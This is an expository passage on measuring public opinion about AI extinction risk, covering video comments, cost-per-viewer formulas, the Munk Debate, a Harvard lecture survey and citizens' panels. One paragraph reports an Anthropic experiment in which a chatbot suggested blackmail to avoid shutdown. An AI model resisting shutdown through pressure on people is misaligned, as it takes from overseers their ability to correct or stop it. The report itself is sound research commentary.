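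Collecting more comments doesn't make them more representative of the public. Tu and Zhao had three times as many comments as Mahmoud and colleagues and got the opposite result. With 65,000 comments, the margin of error from chance is well under one percentage point, but that figure only measures how well the sample represents commenters on those videos. A poll of a thousand randomly chosen adults would be better evidence of what the public thinks.

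Comments are better evidence of what concerns people than of how many people share those concerns. One commenter in Mahmoud and colleagues' study complained that "the rest of us don't get to have a vote" on what a handful of developers are doing. Another asked why OpenAI didn't cure cancer first. An official could learn from these comments that some people object to who is making the decision, or to the order in which the benefits arrive, whatever they think of the danger. She could then ask about these objections in a representative survey to find out how common they are, perhaps in the commenters' own words, which may be clearer than hers.

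### What comments do to readers

Many more people read comments than write them, so comments may also change how viewers respond to a video. The best-known experiment on this concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles. Ashley Anderson, Dominique Brossard, Dietram Scheufele and colleagues published it in 2014 as *The "Nasty Effect"*. They asked 1,183 Americans to read the same blog post about the possible risks and benefits of nanosilver, a material that kills bacteria. Some saw polite comments beneath the post, while others saw comments that made similar points but added insults, such as calling people who disagreed idiots.

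The rude comments pushed readers apart without making them more or less worried as a whole. The gap in perceived risk between people who had supported nanotechnology beforehand and people who had not was wider among readers of rude comments than among readers of polite ones. An average can hide an effect like this. If half of an audience moves five points towards worry and the other half moves five points away, the average stays the same, but the gap between the two halves grows by ten points.

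The researchers assigned the comments at random, so the rudeness accounts for the difference. The result is harder to apply to AI. Few participants can have had strong opinions about nanosilver, whereas many viewers have used ChatGPT and heard about job losses or extinction. These viewers may be harder to persuade, or an insult may push them towards a side they already favour. The post was also balanced, and comments might matter less under a video that argues for one conclusion.

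If the effect carries over, a campaigner whose accurate video draws hostile comments could convince some viewers and put others off. Kasperson and colleagues expected disputes among experts to make people more worried overall. The nanosilver experiment suggests that a quarrel among readers may instead entrench their existing views. An official who sees a furious argument under a video should also be careful about concluding that the public is divided, since the argument may have helped to divide its readers.

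### Putting a price on attention

Organisations that pay for videos want to know which ones are worth the money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a way of comparing them. GiveWell is a non-profit that estimates how much good charities do per dollar, and they wanted something similar for AI safety. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

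views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Of the three weights, Qa is the importance of the audience, with an average person set at 1. It would usually lie between 0.1 and 100, but could reach a billion for a video watched only by the President of the United States. Qf, for fidelity, is how well and how usefully the video conveys its message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early maker of videos on AI safety. Qm is how closely the message matches the one the assessor wants people to hear, from 1 for exactly that message to −1 for its opposite. Dividing the weighted minutes by the cost gives quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

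Miles's own channel is a convenient example. Abramovitch assumed that people watch a third of each video on average and arrived at 31.6 million viewer minutes. He put the cost at $1 million, because Miles had received about $300,000 in grants over three years and had been making videos for about ten. That is 31.6 minutes per dollar before any weighting. Miles's fidelity weight is 1 by definition, and he got an audience weight of 12. If we also set Qm at 1, the result is

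31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen calculate that paying people the average world wage to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advert about 8. Without weights, Miles's channel gets three or four times as many minutes per dollar as these. The rest of its advantage comes from its audience weight of 12. If Miles had the audience weight of 4 given to Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, his result would fall to 126, below the 150 to 300 they consider typical of a good channel.

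The evidence for the 12 is rather thin. Abramovitch asked about 50 people who their favourite AI safety video makers were, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of him. But people already interested in AI safety are the most likely to have liked his videos, and the survey could not include viewers who watched one and lost interest. A video maker commenting on the ranking pointed out that Miles also started first, so people who joined the field early had few others to choose from.

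Some of the data were also unreliable. The commenter said that the minutes for his short clips were too low by a factor of ten, and that with his corrections he would score 389 per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch disputed part of this because he counts unpaid work as a cost. He had estimated Rational Animations' budget from published grants, but the channel told him it had spent $4.4 million, about a quarter more than his method gives. He published the spreadsheet and invited people to change the weights, which makes such errors easier to find.

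A more basic problem is that the formula measures success by the assessor's own values. A misleading video that delivers the preferred message to influential people would score very well, and an accurate one that leaves them doubtful could score below zero. The formula may be reasonable for a donor who is already sure of the message, but it doesn't help an official find out whether public debate has made people better informed.

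### Minutes, emails and learning

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a reply by the same video maker, argues that watch time is a poor measure of whether viewers act. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video about how quickly viewers could email their representatives about AI, using a tool made by the British campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A ControlAI video with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, but the writer believes, from talking to both organisations, that it produced far fewer emails. At the Siliconversations rate it would have produced 35,000. The reply suggests multiplying views by the number of successful requests for action per view.

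Others objected that a viewer's hundredth minute must matter less than the first. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long. The email campaign is a good but incomplete reply to that, since viewers of a small channel may have been more committed from the start. The writer also concedes that counting emails is short-sighted. Someone may take years to change career after watching a video, which click counts would miss.

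The emails that viewers send to their representatives don't measure what they learned from a video. The Siliconversations video said that writing to a representative would take 17 seconds, which is too short to weigh an argument. A senator who receives 2,000 such emails can tell that some people care enough to send them, but not whether they understand the argument for extinction risk or what they would give up to reduce it.

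Researchers can directly test what viewers learn from online videos. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* tested short videos about manipulative language and false choices by running them as YouTube adverts, and about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30 percent of these viewers a single test question. Campaigners could test a video on AI the same way, for example by asking viewers why a machine might resist being switched off. They would also need a comparison group that hadn't seen the video. Researchers have shown AI videos to people in surveys, but those people pay more attention than someone waiting for an advert to end.

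### Videos that campaigners pay for

Advocacy groups now pay popular creators instead of relying on their own channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that all of ControlAI's own videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube channel drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The article also lists the Siliconversations video as a ControlAI collaboration.

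The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since starting a digital media programme the year before, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of what they made in that time concerned AI's effect on society, which could include jobs as well as extinction. On the other side, Meta and OpenAI fund political groups that call the safety movement "doomers" and oppose much of the regulation it wants.

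Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the fellows that hardly anyone watched one of his videos until he changed its title. The video described an experiment by Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. YouTube may have begun recommending it for other reasons, so the new title may not fully explain the increase. The experiment and whatever it showed about the danger were the same under both titles, but people who saw only the new title would have come away with a more frightening idea of it.

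Viewers also need to know who paid for a video. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and shows a short notice at the start of the video. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the SciShow episode as a paid post but does not report what notice its viewers saw. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes other views seriously and wants his audience to hear a range of them. A fan who took the sponsored episode as Green's own warning would have been mistaken.

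Even if each video carries a clear notice of paid promotion, a viewer who sees warnings about AI on five channels may think that five people reached the same conclusion independently, when one organisation paid for all of them. There may be no notice at all if the organisation paid to train the creator rather than for a particular video.

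## Audience opinion before and after public talks and debates

At a live event, organisers can ask everyone the same question before and after the speakers talk. People who pay for online videos rarely learn what viewers thought before watching. Organisers asked these before-and-after questions at a debate in Toronto in 2023 and a lecture at Harvard in 2026, both about whether AI threatens humanity's survival.

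### The Munk Debate of June 2023

Munk Debates, a Canadian series on public issues, held its AI debate on 22 June 2023, three weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Roy Thomson Hall was sold out. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, then all four talked freely for about 40 minutes before their closing statements.

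Tegmark said that AI could do years of research in hours, and might use that ability to develop worse bioweapons or make itself more intelligent. Bengio stressed what malicious people could do with it. LeCun replied that many more good people would have a more powerful form of the same technology. Mitchell called it a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than humans in every respect but with no common-sense understanding of them, according to infonews.ca's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*.

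Before the debate, 67 percent of voters supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email.

Accounts of the second vote differ. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) first gave it as 61 to 39, a figure from the end of the video. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a 4 percent gain for the opponents. The organiser's results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a 3 percent swing against the motion. The best available figure for the final vote is 64 to 36, which a reader copied from that page at the time. The reports of 3 and 4 percent are probably the same result rounded differently, because a fall from 67 to 64 in whole numbers could be a true fall of anywhere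 between 2 and 4 points.

### How a side can win with 36 percent

At a Munk Debate, the side that gains votes wins. LeCun and Mitchell, who argued that AI research doesn't pose an existential threat, therefore won even though nearly two thirds of those who voted at the end thought it did. The rule is reasonable, since a side shouldn't get credit for opinions people held before anyone spoke. But it favours whichever side starts behind, because that side has more people to win over and fewer to lose.

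If the arguments made no difference, and one voter in ten on each side switched only because they found it hard to choose, the supporters would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3. Their share would fall from 67 percent to 63.6, which rounds to the 64 percent recorded in Toronto.

The swing also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. According to a summary by Munk Debates (2023), the news site The Hub reported that only 3 percent of the audience did, but that is the minimum. The totals would be the same if 20 percent of voters had turned against the motion and 17 percent had turned in favour of it. At most, 69 percent could have switched, if all 33 percent who first opposed the motion had come to support it and 36 percent had turned against it. To find the real number, the organisers would have had to match each person's first and second votes.

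The emailed vote is also hard to interpret, because the tally gives only percentages for both votes and von Wendt could not find out how many people answered the email. Even if those who replied were a random sample of a very large audience, about 1,000 replies would be needed before a three-point fall was unlikely to be chance. One side may also have been more likely to reply. If 40 percent of the motion's opponents replied but only 35 percent of its supporters, the result would have been 64 to 36 without anyone changing their mind.

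Von Wendt suspected that the real shift was larger. In the video, people sitting behind the stage vote by raising their hands, and he counted nearly a tie. But they were a small part of the audience, nobody had counted them at the start, and they could see how their neighbours voted.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who spoke at a 2018 debate on AI ethics at the University of Bath, writes that the audience voted before and after with anonymous clickers and saw no results until voting had closed. She noticed that more people thought AI was incompatible with democracy than thought it was bad for society. If the same people answered both questions, some must have believed that AI was incompatible with democracy but not bad for society. Perhaps they had not compared their two answers. A single vote on a motion can't reveal such combinations of views.

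### Rival explanations of the swing

Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark and had expected them to win easily, offers two possible reasons why some people in Toronto may have turned against the motion. He suggests that Mitchell helped LeCun by dismissing the risk altogether, which made LeCun look like the moderate because he accepted that superintelligence was possible. He also thinks the opponents' points, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology, were easier to follow than an unfamiliar argument about machines with the wrong goals.

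A simpler explanation is that LeCun and Mitchell argued better, which is what one person who replied to von Wendt thought. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, the podcasters Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the speakers' arguments largely speculative and complained that Tegmark gave no credible account of how AI would lead to extinction. But good arguments do not always move people towards the side that makes them. The person who replied to von Wendt preferred LeCun and Mitchell's case but still ended up closer to Bengio's view, because he already knew most of what they said.

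Another reader suggested that the content of the arguments hardly mattered. Many people may have supported the motion at first because they are wary of any new technology, then heard two pairs of equally clever people disagree, decided the issue was complicated, and moved towards fifty-fifty. If this is right, votes should also move towards fifty-fifty in debates on other subjects whenever the opening vote is lopsided. Someone could check this using the organiser's records. The explanations that depend on LeCun's manner or Tegmark's omissions are harder to test, because nobody asked the people who switched why they did.

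Some observers think that the speakers talked past one another. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a post on LessWrong, quotes Tegmark as arguing only that the risk "is not zero percent", and LeCun as calling it negligible. A risk of one in a million is both above zero and, to many people, negligible, so a listener could agree with both men and vote either way. LeCun's claim that engineers would prevent a disaster is also compatible with Bengio and Tegmark's claim that people must take the danger seriously in order to prevent one. The distraction hypothesis that Mitchell put forward was about priorities rather than whether the threat exists.

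Speakers on the same side did not always agree. Mitchell argued that superhuman AI was too far off to worry about now. *Munk Debate on AI* notes that LeCun does not seem to share this view. He expected AI to reach and pass human level gradually. Two people who voted against the motion might therefore have disagreed about whether such machines were coming at all. An official would need to know which view was more common, since voters who agreed with Mitchell would see little need for safety research, while those who agreed with LeCun would be relying on it.

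Numbers also caused confusion. Von Wendt's summary originally gave Bengio's estimate of the existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected him in a comment, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. People who heard the figure once in a concert hall could easily have made the same mistake, since von Wendt made it even though he had the video and was trying to record what each speaker thought.

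All this makes the vote hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the opponents gained. Confused people could have switched in either direction. Whatever they had misunderstood, their switching would tend to produce a small gain for the smaller side, as in the example of one voter in ten switching at random.

The LessWrong post proposes a clearer motion, "We should slow down AI capabilities research for the sake of humanity". People voting on it would at least be answering the same question, though the result would measure what they wanted more than what they believed.

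### The Harvard lecture of March 2026

The Harvard study followed individual listeners. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections Kestin had collected from colleagues and others. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

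Kestin and Soares report the results of an audience survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended the talk. Before it, 129 of them answered an anonymous survey on their phones, and 113 answered the same questions afterward. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

For their main question, adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Kestin and Soares asked people to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The share who felt very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17 to 28 percent.

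The change depended on how much people said they had previously heard or read about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All matched respondents | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

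The last row includes one person who had heard nothing at all about the subject.

In the group with a little familiarity, nine people moved, all upwards. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the probability of that would be 0.5⁹, or 1 in 512, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Only two of the self-described experts moved, both downwards. That could easily be chance, since it would happen one time in four. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the objections, but call this result tentative.

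These calculations rule out chance but not other causes of the rise. There was no comparison group, so Soares's arguments may account for only part of it. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge a possible demand effect, which anonymous answers reduce but can't remove.

### How much the average really moved

About half of the audience is missing from the 89. Suppose none of the other 91 people changed their minds at all. The average change across the whole audience would then be

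(89 × 6.4 + 91 × 0) / 180 ≈ 3.2 points,

or half the reported figure. The true average could be lower still if people who disliked the talk left without answering. They would have had to lower their estimates by more than 6 points on average to cancel the rise completely. That seems unlikely, but the survey can't exclude it.

The ranges also make the figure less precise. A move from 59 to 61 percent counted as a rise of 20 points, from a midpoint of 50 to one of 70, while a move from 41 to 59 percent stayed in the same range and counted as no change. These errors may partly cancel out across 89 people, but they matter more in a group of 10 or 15.

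Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when the talk could already have affected the answers. Someone who arrived thinking they had read a moderate amount might have realised how much they had missed and answered "a little". If the people most impressed by Soares were also the most likely to do this, the group with little familiarity would look easier to persuade than it was. Asking the question beforehand would have prevented this.

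Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers are not estimates of the overall risk. A listener might think the risk is 57 percent if nobody intervenes and 10 percent if governments do, and consider the two equally likely. Her overall estimate would be 33.5 percent, but in this survey she would choose the range that contains 57. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, whose median estimate was 5 percent, did not have to make that assumption. Kestin and Soares list this difference as one reason their audience's figures were so much higher.

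Soares co-wrote the study of his own lecture with Kestin, the moderator. They disclose this, and their list of limitations includes most of the weaknesses described here. Still, they had to make choices about wording and interpretation. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and Soares and Kestin treat this as evidence that these people had updated their beliefs. But a listener who was carried away by a good speaker would probably feel more confident too. An independent team should repeat the study with another speaker.

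### Comparing the two audiences

The Toronto audience heard two speakers on each side and moved slightly against the motion, while the Harvard audience heard one author, with challenges from the moderator, and moved towards alarm. These results don't establish that hearing both sides makes people more sceptical or that hearing one side makes them more worried, because the events also differed in their speakers, listeners and questions, and took place almost three years apart, during which AI improved a great deal.

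The two results are in different units. The 3 points in Toronto are a share of voters, and the 6 points at Harvard are a change in average probability. If every supporter of the motion in Toronto had gone from thinking catastrophe 60 percent likely to 90 percent likely, the vote would not have changed.

Neither event shows whether listeners were responding to the arguments or to the people who made them. Von Wendt thinks Mitchell's dismissive manner probably harmed her reputation, while one of his readers thinks most people would have taken it for confidence. At Harvard, Soares presented the whole affirmative case, so listeners were reacting to him as well as to the argument. To measure the speaker's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign listeners to hear the same argument from different speakers.

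If more people want tickets to an event than there are seats, the organisers can easily get a comparison group by holding a lottery and asking the losers the same questions on the same days. The difference between winners' and losers' answers would be the effect of attending, because both groups had wanted to go. It would still combine the effects of speaker and argument, but not include changes that came from answering twice or from that week's news.

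Even if tickets to a talk were assigned by lottery, a survey of the audience would describe only the kind of people who apply. Before the talk at Harvard, 93 percent of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70 percent agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates only about 40 percent did. An official who wants to know what ordinary citizens think after hearing the arguments would do better with a panel of citizens chosen at random.

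Nobody has reported whether the changes lasted. The Harvard audience answered the second survey straight after the event. The Toronto audience voted by email after leaving the hall, and nobody asked them again. One Harvard result gives some reason to doubt that the changes lasted. If talks like this one permanently raised people's estimates, those who had already heard a great deal about the subject should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, but prior familiarity had no significant correlation with the first answer. Afterwards, people with less familiarity tended to give higher estimates than people with more.

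The effect of a first talk may fade, or people who keep reading may eventually meet good objections. Newcomers who choose to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may also be unusually worried to begin with. Asking the 89 people again after six months would help decide between these explanations, but they would be hard to find because the survey was anonymous.

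## Citizens' panels on contested technology

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people who study a public question on behalf of everyone else. Organisers draw the members by lot or recruit them to resemble the population in age, sex and similar characteristics. The members receive a balanced briefing, question experts over days or weeks, and write down their conclusions. In a related method, the deliberative poll, hundreds of people discuss an issue and answer the same questions before and after. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, but its members, unlike those of a panel, had chosen to attend and listened for about an hour.

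According to Marchant and Askland (2003), in *GM Foods*, most ways of consulting the public either involve only a few people, usually from interest groups, or are open to everyone but do nothing to make sure that participants know the subject. A panel gives its members time and information to learn the subject. It is still small, so its claim to represent other people depends on how the organisers choose the members. A lottery helps, but it only decides who gets an invitation. Agence Europe (2024) reported that Belgium sent out 16,000 invitations to fill 60 places on a panel about AI. The people who replied may have been more interested in AI than those who didn't.

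### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard disclosed plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where researchers would combine genetic material from different organisms. Some people feared dangerous bacteria would escape. Harvard's own scientists "disagreed violently" about the hazards, according to *One city's concern*, a February 1977 press report. The city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and asked for a review board, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* recounts.

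In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the board. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists. The city needed a board because scientists disagreed, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a view. He therefore approached residents with varied backgrounds, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, and an infectious disease doctor. None of them did scientific research. The board was less independent than a panel drawn by lot, since Sullivan picked the members himself and the city's health commissioner chaired it.

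Sullivan asked the board only whether research at the second-highest of four levels of laboratory containment might harm public health in the city. Members received material from both sides. They could ask the universities for laboratory plans and, with Sullivan's approval, hire scientific consultants. The board recommended letting the research go ahead if it followed the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, and met extra conditions. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the council then turned the recommendations into law. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules went beyond the federal ones by requiring safety training and putting representatives of laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the work.

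George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Their praise is good evidence that the board treated both sides fairly, but not that it judged the danger correctly. The rules also did less economic harm than one might expect. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call them the most restrictive in the United States but argue that they helped to anchor the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* attributes this to clear rules, which made it safer for firms and lenders to invest. But Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, so the industry might have grown there anyway.

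### "GM Nation?" and its check on the volunteers

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It sponsored a six-week public debate called "GM Nation?", which cost £500,000 according to the New Statesman (2003). The debate's steering board included supporters and opponents of GM farming. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire. About 20,000 people came to the meetings, and the organisers received 36,553 questionnaires. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, reports that 54 percent of respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain and only 2 percent would accept them in any circumstances.

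The organisers knew that people with strong opinions were more likely to take part, so as a check they recruited 77 members of the public to reflect the population and put them in ten small groups. They excluded people already involved in the controversy, The Open University explains. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and in between its members investigated the subject and kept diaries. They were more uncertain than the people at the open meetings and more willing to accept that GM crops might have benefits, but their attitudes hardened between the two meetings. According to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003), the official report concluded that the more people engaged with the subject, the more intense their concerns became.

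That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The organisers called the 77 people a "control" on the open meetings, but the 77 had no comparison group, so the hardening could have come from news coverage or from answering twice. Even a random sample of 77 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The debate's official evaluators describe their work in Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. They observed meetings, interviewed members of the steering board and commissioned a national survey of 1,363 people that repeated questions from the debate's own questionnaire. In the survey, 36 percent opposed GM, 13 percent favoured it and 39 percent were undecided, according to a press report that GMWatch reproduces. But 85 percent thought that people knew too little about the long-term health effects of GM food, according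 to Ipsos' *GM Food*. The open debate had therefore reflected a widespread public concern but overstated how many people flatly opposed the technology.

The GM industry's trade body blamed campaign groups, claiming they had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the questionnaires. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this, according to Açık Radyo's *GM crops?*. Self-selection alone could explain the exaggeration.

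Rowe and colleagues also criticised the organisers for being slow to settle the debate's purpose and for allowing too little time. The government had promised to take the public's views into account, but it later set its policy with no clear input from the results. While the debate was still under way, the New Statesman proposed two tests for such exercises. Officials should begin willing to accept conclusions they dislike, and a formal procedure should require them to explain why they reject any recommendation. Cambridge's council came much closer to passing these tests than the British government.

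### Panels on AI

The People's Panel on AI met in November 2023, during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its members, who came from across England, questioned experts, attended events around the summit and followed the news from it. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens, according to Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI, organised the panel with support from the Mozilla Foundation and others. The group's *Annual Report 2023–24* describes the panel as one of two activities meant to influence this and later summits, along with an open letter to the prime minister. A group with that campaign might well welcome the panel's first recommendation, which is a reason to look closely at the briefing members received, but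 not to assume that anyone gave them the idea.

Belgium's foreign ministry hired the consultancy Missions Publiques to run a citizens' panel during the country's presidency of the EU Council in 2024, according to the consultancy's *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The 60 members met over three weekends and agreed on nine key messages, which called for responsible AI that serves everyone. They also found that the EU's AI Act did not fully match citizens' concerns, according to the Belgian EU Presidency's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*. EU negotiators had settled the law's main terms in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so its members could hope to influence only later decisions.

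The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. They obtained 7,000 random addresses from the national statistics office, surveyed 734 people, and brought 40 together for four days. The group produced 20 proposals. The European Commission has since held a larger panel on democracy, with about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. AI was only one of its subjects, which also included political transparency, education and inequality, so its 23 recommendations can't reflect much deliberation on AI.

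### Measuring changes of mind

Some of the best-designed AI deliberations are those that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) has run with Meta, the company that owns Facebook. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed what principles should guide the way AI chatbots deal with users. Meta paid, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, designed and delivered the event. Stanford also surveyed a control group, which did not take part in the discussions, and calculated a "difference in differences":

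effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

If support for a proposal rises from 50 to 62 percent among participants and from 48 to 52 percent in the control group, the estimated effect of taking part is 12 − 4 = 8 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes the effect of outside events, such as a news story about chatbots in the same month, provided both groups would have moved by the same amount without the discussion. Stanford compared the groups' demographics and initial attitudes, which helps readers judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

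The discussions made people more receptive to chatbots, according to MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People*. In the British GM groups, attitudes had hardened. The two results can't be compared directly, but they don't support the idea that learning about a technology always makes people like it more, or always makes them fear it.

For a workshop on AI regulation in December 2024, the organisers of vTaiwan, a public consultation project in Taiwan, collected opinions online and had participants discuss the five statements that had divided people most. Only 30 percent changed their minds about whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, a sign of entrenched views, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

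The researchers measured polarisation by dividing the standard deviation of opinions afterwards by the standard deviation before, and consensus by 1/(1 + standard deviation). If the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 1, the polarisation index is 0.67 and the consensus index rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Both indexes measure only how spread out the opinions are, so they are not separate findings. Both would also improve if shy participants went along with confident ones.

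### Who chooses the question

An organiser can steer a panel by deciding what its members read and which experts they meet. The choice of question may matter even more. In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in a Stanford forum with 503 people in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should build more capable agents at all. Even sincere answers may therefore be of little use to an official considering limits on AI development.

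Organisers can reduce steering by sharing control with people who disagree. The Belgian panel had an oversight committee, and the board of "GM Nation?" included both supporters and opponents. Before anyone wrote the materials, that board held nine workshops to find out how ordinary people saw the issue. Eight of them were with people not already active on it. Briefings may also have less influence than critics fear. The Open University says most people found the official "GM Nation?" video uninspiring and largely ignored it. A more rigorous check for steering would be to draw two panels from the same pool, let rival experts write a briefing for each, and see whether the panels reach similar conclusions.

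Extinction has received much less attention in these exercises than everyday uses of AI. The projects in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* concern chatbots, agents and the reliability of information. A Canadian peace group, Project Save the World, held a five-week inquiry into AI risk from October 2025, but with its own members, who registered and promised to study beforehand. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as an example of how citizens' assemblies work, but acknowledges that organisers should ideally choose participants by lot. The group's members are probably more worried about global catastrophes than the general public.

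### What happened to the recommendations

None of the AI panels had an effect as clear as the Cambridge board's. Two members of the People's Panel spoke at an industry summit on digital ethics, and Connected by Data (2024) turned its experience into a briefing for policymakers. This suggests that people heard about the panel, but not that it changed a minister's decision. The Belgian foreign ministry promised that the vision of the panel it had organised would inform the policies of the government and the European Commission. A Meta official told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using such input was "very real", but that it was still working out how.

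Supporters of panels now want a more permanent role for them. The Citizens' Track on AI, whose interim secretariat is Connected by Data, campaigns to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. Inviting citizens to speak there would be more useful if governments also had to reply to what the citizens said.

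### Can a panel judge a technical risk?

A panel of forty people cannot work out in four days how likely a superintelligence is to escape human control, when specialists have disagreed about it for years. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are instead best suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values. These decisions don't normally require diagnosing a technical incident, and they benefit from being made slowly. This view is close to Collins and Evans's division between technical and political questions.

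Asking a panel how much risk it would accept works well only if the decision doesn't depend on which forecast is right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. If a panel would accept a risk of up to 5 percent in return for the benefits of AI, both estimates fall within its limit. If it would accept only 0.1 percent, both exceed it. If it sets the limit at 1 percent, only the experts' estimate exceeds it, so officials still have to decide which estimate to believe.

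A panel can avoid having to settle some expert disagreements by recommending conditions. The Cambridge board recommended that laboratories contain the bacteria and train their staff, without settling exactly how dangerous the bacteria were. With superintelligence, experts such as LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about whether containment would work, so a panel that made safe containment a condition would still need to say what evidence of safety it would accept.

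## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Most people come across the idea of AI extinction in a headline or a short video rather than on a citizens' panel. Researchers have tried to measure how one such message affects people's beliefs about the risk, their support for regulation, and their willingness to do something themselves, such as sign a petition. A message can change one of these without changing the others.

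### Extinction headlines and present harms

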